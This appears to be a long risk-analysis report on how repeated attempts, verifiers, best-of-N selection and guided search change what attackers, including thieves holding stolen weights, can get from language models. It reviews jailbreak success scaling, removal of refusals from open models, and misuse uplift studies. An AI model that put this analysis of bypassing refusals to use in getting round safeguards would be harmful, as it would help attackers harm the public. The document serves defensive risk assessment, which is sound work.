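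Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the small size of the test sets. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once the model has complied with nearly all the others, the average curve is just the curve for that request, and the chance that a model keeps refusing a single request always falls exponentially with repeated attempts. Biroli checked this explanation by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. The exponential part began later in larger subsets, as expected if the hardest request is responsible.

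Both accounts therefore involve a hardest request with some minimum chance of success. Halder and colleagues treat that minimum as a property of the model under a strong attack, which adding more requests to the test would not change, while Biroli argues that it depends on which requests are on the list and that a longer list would lower it. His results on subsets of the requests support his account for his own data, but he varied requests differently from Halder and colleagues and did not repeat their attacks. Running those attacks on a much longer list would do more to show which account is right than another fit to the same few hundred requests.

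*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of attack and fits another candidate curve, a saturating exponential, to their success as the attacker's computing effort grows. This curve rises quickly and then levels off, so it would suit a set that includes requests the attacker can never get answered. Under Biroli's stricter scoring, up to 43 of his 400 requests got no harmful answer in any of his attempts. A single beta curve can fail here because it assumes that every request eventually gets a harmful answer.

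Errors by automatic judges are another reason to doubt the tail. Biroli had people check 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. Of the answers his main judge had flagged as harmful, only 14% were, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. A judge that wrongly flags just one refusal in 1,000 will record a success on almost every request within 10,000 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Biroli also tested only models with 3 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have.

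The dispute matters to developers mainly beyond the tested range. All these curves can describe a few hundred attempts fairly well, but their predictions for a million differ widely. Biroli concludes from his version that, among models with the same typical resistance, those that resist unevenly across requests give in to more requests early on but keep refusing a few for much longer. If a small number of requests could lead to catastrophe, a developer might reasonably accept some early failures on other requests to make the model refuse those few for longer.

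### Rare failures across many queries

A developer with millions of customers also has to worry about failures that no single person is trying hard to cause. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Most tests use hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model handles billions a day, so a failure too rare to show up in testing can be almost certain to happen in use.

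Their method starts from the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. A test that records one answer per query shows only whether the behaviour occurred. Estimating the underlying probability shows how close each query came, even if every recorded answer was harmless. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for n different queries, the chance of at least one failure when each is sent once is

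1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, but with a different p for each attempt. A few queries with unusually high p often account for most of the risk, so the forecast depends on how high the largest values of p will be in a bigger sample.

Jones and colleagues found that −log p for the riskiest query, where p is its chance of producing the behaviour, tends to fall as a power law in the number of queries. Suppose that p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p has dropped from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. For the riskiest of 100,000 queries, −log p would then be about 1.8, so a model that looked safe in a test with 1,000 queries would produce the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts at that query.

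They applied the method to older Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the probability for the single riskiest query over a wider range of test sizes. Those forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time.

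A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast to learn that a failure is likely before any customer sees one. The forecast is less reliable against a determined attacker, because Jones and colleagues assumed that people misusing the model do not adjust their queries in response to its answers, and that queries in use resemble those in the test. Their curve is also based on only the ten riskiest queries in each test, so a few unusual ones can shift it a lot. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful text, not useful instructions in general.

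### Refusal and ability

Someone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its refusals. After that, they repeat attempts only because the model often fails to give a right answer. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy West Point, describes a pilot test of how readily models assist with terrorism. In that test, open models that others had modified to remove refusals had almost no guardrails left.

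Simple arithmetic separates getting past refusals from getting right answers. Let r be the chance that a model complies on a given attempt and c the chance that an answer is good enough to use once the model complies. The chance that one attempt succeeds is then

p = r × c

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1 time in 100, and 1 in 20 of its compliant answers succeeds. An API customer then has a 1 in 2,000 chance per attempt and needs about 6,000 attempts to be 95% sure of success. A thief who has removed the refusals needs only 59. This hundredfold reduction comes from removing the safeguards, and an ordinary quota might well allow 59 attempts. If only 1 in 10,000 compliant answers succeeds, the thief still needs about 30,000 attempts, and having no quota matters much more. If no compliant answer ever succeeds, neither removing the refusals nor repeating the request helps.

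Most jailbreaking studies provide much evidence about how often attacks get past a model's refusals but little about how useful the resulting answers are. Zhang and colleagues graded usefulness as well in one set of tests on three small models. Attackers got through on 104 requests, but only 33 produced operationally useful details under a strict standard. A high attack success rate can therefore overstate what the attacker gains, particularly when the model knows little about the subject.

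In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined user could make gpt-oss, one of its open-weight models. Its researchers could disable the model's refusals without harming its abilities. They then tried to raise its dangerous abilities with further training, tools and extra computation, including repeated sampling. Overall, the modified model still scored below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were private. On biological risks, it was at best slightly ahead of other open models.

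A model can have weak refusals and still lack the ability to carry out an attack, as tests of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed. British and American government institutes tested it in 2026 on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to exploit the flaws, but it fully succeeded on none of them. The strongest models succeeded on about 20. One possible reason, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Kimi K3's training data lacked material on offensive hacking.

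Moonshot deliberately removed such material from the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse after it published the weights. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Unlike a refusal, this kind of protection leaves no hidden ability for a user to unlock by removing a safeguard. But the cuts only partly worked. They doubled the model's failures, lowering its success rate from 90.5% to 81%, still far above Kimi K3's 33.3%. Moonshot had trained the new model much more than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the resulting improvement. Much of what a model needs for hacking is probably ordinary software skill, which a developer cannot remove without spoiling the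 product.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the released model has become unable to solve the lost tasks or only less likely to solve them. If it had an even chance of solving each failed task on a second attempt, its score would rise from 81% to 90.5%, the same as the version without the cuts. If it instead lacks a fact that it needs and cannot work out, thousands of retries might not raise its score at all.

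A user with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in, or let the model look it up with a search tool. Either would take more effort than removing refusals, because the user would first have to find the right material. Switching models might be easier. Constantin reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, more than the released Kimi did.

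## How can an attacker tell the one good answer from thousands of bad ones?

Attackers often can't tell which answer is good, so coverage is only an upper limit on what repeated attempts are worth. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, a thousand answers take more than 80 hours. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts therefore needs an automatic check.

Brown and colleagues measured the gap between coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer) and usable answers. With an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.44% after 10,000. They then tried three ways of choosing one answer per problem: taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and taking a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range of attempts, the method that improved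 most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct. The extra 9,900 attempts produced right answers to another 15% of the problems, but the three methods chose almost none of those answers.

*When More Sampling Hurts* explains why voting stops improving. The more attempts are counted, the more reliably the vote picks the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Fifty attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but the wrong one will almost always win the vote.

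Voting can therefore do no better than the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* puts this limit at 45% for a 1-billion-weight Llama model on 500 MATH problems. Voting reached that level after about 64 attempts and then barely changed, while coverage climbed to 88% by 256 attempts. Voting also needs answers that match, so it suits problems with numerical answers but not programs or written plans, which are rarely identical.

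### The ceiling set by false positives

A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer separately can pick out one that appears only once in a thousand attempts. How useful it is depends on its false positives. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability t × p, and both wrong and accepted with probability f × (1 − p). The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

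t × p / [t × p + f × (1 − p)]

If p = 0.001 and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, a thousand attempts produce one right answer on average. The verifier accepts it along with about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would produce about 1,000 right answers and 9,990 accepted wrong ones, so the share would still be about 9%. More attempts cannot raise this share because the formula for it does not include the number of attempts.

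More attempts do help at first, because a small batch may contain nothing that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a right answer when someone picks one accepted answer at random. It is the share above multiplied by

1 − (1 − s)^N

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. In the example, the attacker's chance is 0.1% with one attempt, 6.1% with 100 and 9.1% with 1,000, and it stays there. Going from a quota of 100 attempts to no quota at all adds only 3 percentage points. With a perfect verifier, the chance would be 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

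The next table shows the share of accepted answers that are right for verifiers of different quality, assuming that they accept every right answer.

| Chance of success per attempt | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 1% | Verifier accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

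Most of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong unless f, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, is smaller than p, the chance that an attempt is correct. This limits the value of unlimited attempts, because they matter most on tasks where p is very low, and those tasks need the most accurate verifiers.

The ceiling matters less to an attacker who can try several answers. In the example, the verifier cuts a thousand candidates down to about 11, and trying all 11 for real may take little effort. The ceiling matters more if the attacker gets only one chance, or if a failure would alert the target. The attacker also cannot be sure the 11 include a right answer, because the same verifier would accept about ten answers in a thousand even on a task the model can never solve.

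A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of right answers from 9% to 91% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. In practice, different checks often make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to the same 500 MATH problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one barely changed the final success rate, though it did add 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 64 attempts to choose from. A thief can have a stolen model check its own answers as often as they like, but the model will probably miss many of the mistakes it tends to make.

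Answers that come only after many failures deserve the most suspicion. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts recheck solutions to mathematical problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that had needed at most two attempts, and 49% of the solutions to problems that had needed five to eight. The formula predicts this pattern, since problems that take more attempts tend to have a lower p. Two AI judges that rechecked solutions from the harder group rejected only 13% and 24% of them.

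### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying until its answer passed a check. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a few tests per task. They used these original tests as the verifier, then used much more thorough tests, written later by other researchers, to find out which of the accepted programs really worked. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

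The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and more attempts do not change that share. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs work and a strong model's first attempt works 85% of the time, the weak model cannot match the strong one even with infinite attempts. Several of the models tested could not match GPT-4o's first attempt for this reason.

A strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch than a weak model's, but its accepted answers can still be more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. If a model with the first false-positive rate were right 5% of the time and a model with the second were right 90% of the time, about 78% of the weaker model's accepted programs would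 work, compared with 97% of the stronger model's. A thief with a stronger model would get better accepted answers, but would need more thorough tests to catch the remaining errors.

Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does damage. They assumed that computation was free. A working program scored 1 point, an accepted program that didn't work lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no acceptable program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models compared, and with a high enough penalty it was best not to try at all.

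The best number of attempts was often below 10 because the tasks varied so much in difficulty. Once the models had solved the easy tasks, the hard ones produced a growing share of false positives. But for some models, including Code Llama, false positives increased much more gradually, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

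The penalty for a failed attempt varies by attacker. A criminal with thousands of possible targets may lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, so a long run of attempts can still be worthwhile. An intruder who expects to be caught after one failure faces a high penalty and has reason to act only on answers they trust. The low numbers from HumanEval do not apply directly to either case, because they come from short exercises with human-written tests.

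### When the check is exact

The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Proof checkers have this property, as Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge. With such a verifier, the attacker can keep sampling until an answer passes, and the success rate equals coverage.

A verifier that rejects some right answers hinders the attacker much less than one that accepts wrong answers. If it accepts only half of the right answers, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts. Such errors are common in software tests. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-competition problems rejected solutions that were supposed to be correct. For 11.3% of the software bugs they studied, rerunning the tests on the same program could give a different result.

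Repeated attempts can work even if the verifier is imperfect. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the chance of success by at most the number of attempts multiplied by the verifier's false positive rate. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in a million, false positives lower the chance of success over 10,000 attempts by at most 1 percentage point. Unlimited attempts therefore help most when the attacker can check answers exactly or almost exactly.

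### Choosing the highest score

Some tasks have no clear pass or fail. One research plan or persuasive letter may simply be better than another, and the obvious approach is best-of-N selection, keeping the answer with the highest score. Returns grow slowly even if the scorer is perfect. If the quality of the answers follows a bell curve, the best of N is on average this far above the mean:

| Number of attempts | Standard deviations above the mean |
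|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 improves the best answer by about as much as going from one attempt to seven.

An imperfect scorer reduces these gains because some answers get high scores by luck. Suppose the score equals true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The highest-scoring answer out of 10,000 would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, instead of the 3.9 expected with a perfect scorer. More attempts would still improve the result, but more slowly.

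True quality can also fall as attempts increase, an effect called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using versions of GPT-3. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then chose the best of N answers according to a small model and scored that answer with the large one. As N grew, the true score first rose and then fell. They described the improvement over a single attempt as

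d × (α − β × d), where d = √[ln N − (N − 1)/N]

and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the improvement would peak at about 1,400 attempts. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N selection can get worse once N passes a critical value. More attempts are more likely to include a good answer, but they also turn up more of the rare answers that the scorer badly overrates. The benefit of extra attempts shrinks as N grows, while the possible harm from overrated answers grows in proportion to √N. An attacker may have no way of knowing which N works best for a particular task.

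Huang and colleagues also devised a cautious selection rule, which limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare answer. They proved that its results never fall below a guaranteed level, however many attempts are made. In a test on GSM8K, accuracy under ordinary best-of-N selection rose and then fell as attempts increased, but it did not fall under the cautious rule. An attacker can therefore avoid the decline by using this rule. But no selection rule can fully make up for an inaccurate scorer, and extra attempts eventually stop helping.

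*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) connects this limit to the amount of data used to train the scorer. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. In the paper's theoretical model, the improvement grows roughly as the square root of log N, until N, the number of attempts, is about as large as the number of relevant comparisons. Going from a thousand attempts to a million would then make the improvement only about 1.4 times as large, and would require about a thousand times as much data. The predicted effect of more data closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

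A scorer can also work well on one subject and poorly on another. Iyengar examined a score that combined many AI judges and reward models. The highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time on MATH problems but only about 43% on GPQA. A single AI judge did better on GPQA, at 46–49%.

### Feedback in different kinds of attack

Most of these experiments use mathematics and programming, where researchers can easily check answers. Harmful tasks vary widely in how quickly, cheaply and reliably an attacker can tell whether an answer works.

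Attackers usually get the best feedback when the target is software. An attacker with their own copy of a program can often learn within seconds or minutes whether an attack on it works, at little cost and without anyone noticing. The test is nearly exact for that copy, although the real target may have different settings or extra defences. The results can guide later attempts as well as sort finished ones. An attacker who cannot copy the target loses much of this advantage, because they must run each test on a live system, where it may be detected.

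In persuasion and fraud, the real test is how people react. A model can rate thousands of messages in advance, but its scores are imperfect and prone to over-optimisation. Real reactions are more reliable but slower to collect, and one person's reply reveals little. By ordinary statistical standards, telling a message that works on 1% of people from one that works on 1.5% takes about 7,700 recipients for each. Sending that many messages also gives email providers, banks and victims more chances to notice a pattern. Generating more versions is easy, so the main limit is how many people the attacker can test them on.

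In mass fraud, however, a failed message often does the sender little harm. The sender may not need to know which message is best if a small share of recipients respond to an ordinary one. The number of people reached therefore probably matters more than a long search for the perfect message.

Feedback is usually slowest and most expensive in biology and chemistry. A written procedure can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory, and testing it may take days or weeks of skilled work and scarce materials. An attacker who can test only a few procedures therefore gains little from generating a thousand. A failed test may also leave it unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the person following them made a mistake.

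The best published evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, while the others had only the internet. Everyone could attempt each task as often as they liked. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within the range of chance.

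The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

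Recognising good answers seems to have been part of the difficulty. People in the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The models often gave wrong details, and novices may not know enough to spot them. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful on the one task where the researchers could check this. The trial did not test thousands of automated attempts, but its results suggest that more advice may not help much if the user cannot judge it.

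Results were very different when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Models can therefore help a novice give much better answers without making them equally capable in a laboratory.

Models have improved since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, particularly if future users have better tools or automated laboratory equipment. A trained scientist might benefit more than a novice, because they could reject many bad suggestions before spending time and materials on them.

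## What does guided search add to independent attempts?

In a guided search, an attacker uses earlier results to choose what to try next. On a task with many steps, this can take much less work than independent attempts. Epoch AI's ten-step problem, with a 50% chance of success at each step, takes about 1,024 independent attempts on average, or roughly 10,000 steps of work. An attacker who can check each step and retry it until it is right needs an average of two tries per step, or about 20 tries for the whole task.

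The gap widens as tasks get longer. If a task has s steps and each try at a step succeeds with probability q, the average cost is

(1/q)^s blind attempts, or s/q step-attempts with checking

If a task has 20 steps and each try at a step has even odds of success, it takes an average of about a million independent attempts at the whole task, or 40 tries at single steps if each step is checked before moving on. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result. The computation needed to sample whole answers can double with every extra step, but with perfect scores for partial answers, choosing step by step takes computation that grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

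Good feedback can therefore make a quota matter less. An ordinary API customer can afford 20 step-attempts, so a thief would gain little from being able to make thousands. Unlimited use matters more when feedback is patchy and the search still takes thousands of tries, or when a search keeps improving its answer for as long as it runs.

### When the saving shrinks

The ten-step example assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check accepts every correct step but also some wrong ones, and that a single wrong step spoils the result. The attacker discovers the mistake only through an exact test at the end, and then starts again.

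| Share of wrong steps accepted | Chance that all ten accepted steps are right | Step-attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 91% | 22 |
| 10% | 39% | 47 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 769 |
| All | 0.1% | 10,240 |

Even a mediocre check saves a lot of work over ten steps, but its errors build up on longer tasks. If the check accepts 10% of wrong steps, only about 1 run in 14,000 would complete 100 steps without a mistake.

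Late feedback also increases the number of step-attempts needed. If mistakes show up only after every fifth step, the attacker has to redo blocks of five steps, and each block succeeds on average once in 32 tries. The average total rises from 20 step-attempts to 320. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which scores that arrive just one step late make step-by-step selection no better than using no scores. A late score can still show that the previous step was bad, so they devised a method that sometimes deletes recent work and tries another route. They proved that this backtracking stops many kinds of scoring error from building up.

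Some steps can be tried only once. If three of the ten steps are like this, the overall chance of success is 1 in 8, however often the attacker repeats the other seven. If a mistake instead sends the attacker back to the beginning, the task takes an average of 2,046 attempts at individual steps, even when the check catches every mistake immediately.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how far correction at each step can go under good conditions. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time, and collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. The model completed the puzzle without an error.

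If q is the chance that one answer is right, m the required lead in votes and s the number of steps, their formula for the chance of a perfect run is

[1 + ((1 − q)/q)^m]^(−s)

With q = 0.999 and a million steps, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of two votes at each step raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

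The experiment used voting instead of an outside check, so the model's most likely answer had to be the right move at every step. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, so it only had to carry it out. Few real tasks come with a known plan and a million tiny steps. The experiment took more than three million answers, all through OpenAI's ordinary API, so a guided search can still use a model heavily.

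### Scoring partial answers

Beam search applies the step-by-step idea to reasoning in text. With a budget of 16, for example, a model writes 16 possible first steps and a scorer rates them. The search keeps the best four, has the model write four continuations of each, and repeats this until the answers are complete. More general forms of tree search can look several steps ahead or return to branches they dropped.

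In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early comparison of beam search and best-of-N selection on MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2. They trained their scorer by having the model finish many partial solutions and recording how often it reached the right answer. Beam search clearly did better when the budget was small, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 answers, and it often fell behind.

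The probable reason is that the searches over-optimised for the scorer. Some produced solutions padded with repetitive steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long, because the scorer rated them highly. Searches that looked further ahead did even worse for the same amount of computation. Beam search helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the easiest problems, larger budgets made its results worse, and on the hardest, no method made much progress.

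Snell and colleagues could match best-of-N selection with up to four times less computation by choosing a method to suit each problem's difficulty. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers per problem and left that computation out of the comparison. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how often the scorer rated partial answers, and reported accuracy up to 3.6% higher than best-of-N selection with over 52% less computation.

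These gains are much smaller than the 500-fold saving in the ten-step example. A learned scorer gives far weaker guidance than an exact check, and a mathematical solution may not divide neatly into steps that succeed or fail separately.

### Editing the best answer so far

Evolutionary search improves complete answers over many rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a model edits some of the better programs found so far, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones go into later rounds. The programs are often search algorithms themselves, in which case the model only has to write a good search method, which ordinary software can run on a large scale with relatively little compute.

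AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical records, but independent attempts can sometimes do the same. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, made 25,600 independent attempts at an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The best one beat AlphaEvolve's result, although AlphaEvolve had used older models. Building on earlier work helped far more in writing fast code for graphics processors. The best of 25,600 independent programs took 5,352 microseconds to run, while a search that reused its earlier programs found one that took 2,061 microseconds with the same number of attempts.

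Many published comparisons overstate the advantage of evolutionary search because they count programs, not the text a model processes. A prompt for an edit includes earlier programs and grows as the search goes on. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each edit used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent attempt. With equal numbers of tokens, evolutionary search's lead over independent attempts was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and 23–28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem.

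Oved and colleagues think that this problem allows a long series of small improvements, so editing a good answer keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good and took far fewer resources. Their figures may understate what evolutionary search can do with a very large budget, because it was still improving at the end of the comparison, when independent attempts had mostly levelled off.

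They also found that evolutionary search spreads the scorer's mistakes. On a task that involved scheduling 300 transactions, the apparent winner scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same trick. Best-of-N selection can pick such an answer by accident, but evolutionary search then builds new answers from it.

A simple search can work well. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program so far and asked small open models for edits to it. This set a record among published methods for packing circles into a square, in under five hours on eight processors. It also beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem but was no better than independent attempts on a third problem. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared methods on nine problems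 with $20 for each. Independent attempts matched or beat an established evolutionary system on four problems, and a simple method that built on earlier answers did so on six.

Repeating a guided search can also help, because one run may get stuck where another does not. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the best of 40 evolutionary runs on the geometry problem scored 15–19% higher than a single run, depending on the method. The method that scored highest with one run did not score highest with 40.

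### One long run or many short ones?

An agent can also search within a single run by testing its work, reading the error messages and trying again. In some newer systems, such as *AgentDiscover* (2026), the agent chooses which earlier answers to build on instead of following a fixed evolutionary loop.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the broadest test of long runs. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them on cyberattacks. On the other five, it gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run. They could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and received summaries of their earlier work when the record grew too long.

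Larger token budgets helped on some benchmarks but hardly at all on others. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Gains on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical questions) were only about 0.3 points. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already as high as 16 million tokens, which left less room for improvement.

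Telling the models whether an answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback had a smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks. The models often stopped making progress after a few submissions and began to repeat themselves, even with plenty of tokens left.

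McFadyen and colleagues then compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget. The percentages below measure coverage, so they don't account for the difficulty of picking the right answer.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
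| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the two question-and-answer tests, ten separate runs began to outperform one long run early. On the three benchmarks where models used tools, an agent needed millions of tokens to make progress, so splitting a smaller budget left each run too short. Newer models also gained less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run, though the test had only 12 problems. If this trend continues, a thief with a better model may gain less from repeating short attempts and more from running each attempt longer.

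Long runs can stall too, and sharing results between agents may then be a better use of the hardware. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on 12 tasks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. Each agent had up to 12 hours. On one task, extending an agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Running two agents for 6 hours and having them share their findings raised the score by 5.4 points with the same total agent time.

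With 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working alone. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8–30% on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran one. Sharing raises the average score of each team, while having several teams keeps some of the benefit of luck. On the task just mentioned, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 agents should score about

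52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8 ≈ 82

and the best of ten teams about

79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5 ≈ 92

The teams' measured advantage was slightly larger than this predicts. An attacker with enough hardware for 100 agents may therefore gain more by organising them well than by adding more.

### Which parts of search need the weights?

Most of these methods need only a model's replies. A customer with ordinary API access can run evolutionary searches, use voting at each step, operate teams of agents and have a separate model score partial answers. Someone who has the weights can also read the model's token probabilities and internal states, share computation between branches of a search, and train the model on its own successful runs.

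The backtracking method of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes access to token probabilities. Some APIs reveal a few of these, and a customer can estimate others by asking the model to continue the same text many times. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses this kind of estimation. It takes about 400 samples to measure a probability near one half to within 5 percentage points. Having the weights mainly saves work here, because an attacker can then compute the exact probability in one calculation.

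Internal states are the numbers a model computes to produce each token. They might show that a line of reasoning is going wrong before the text does, which would give a search earlier feedback. None of the experiments above used internal states this way, so they don't show how much it would help.

Reusing computation across branches reduces the total a search needs without changing its answers. If 64 branches share a 10,000-token beginning and each add 500 tokens, processing them separately takes 672,000 tokens. Processing the beginning only once reduces that to 42,000, a sixteenth as many. Developers can also reuse this computation on their own servers, and some charge less for repeated beginnings, so the thief's advantage depends on prices as well as access.

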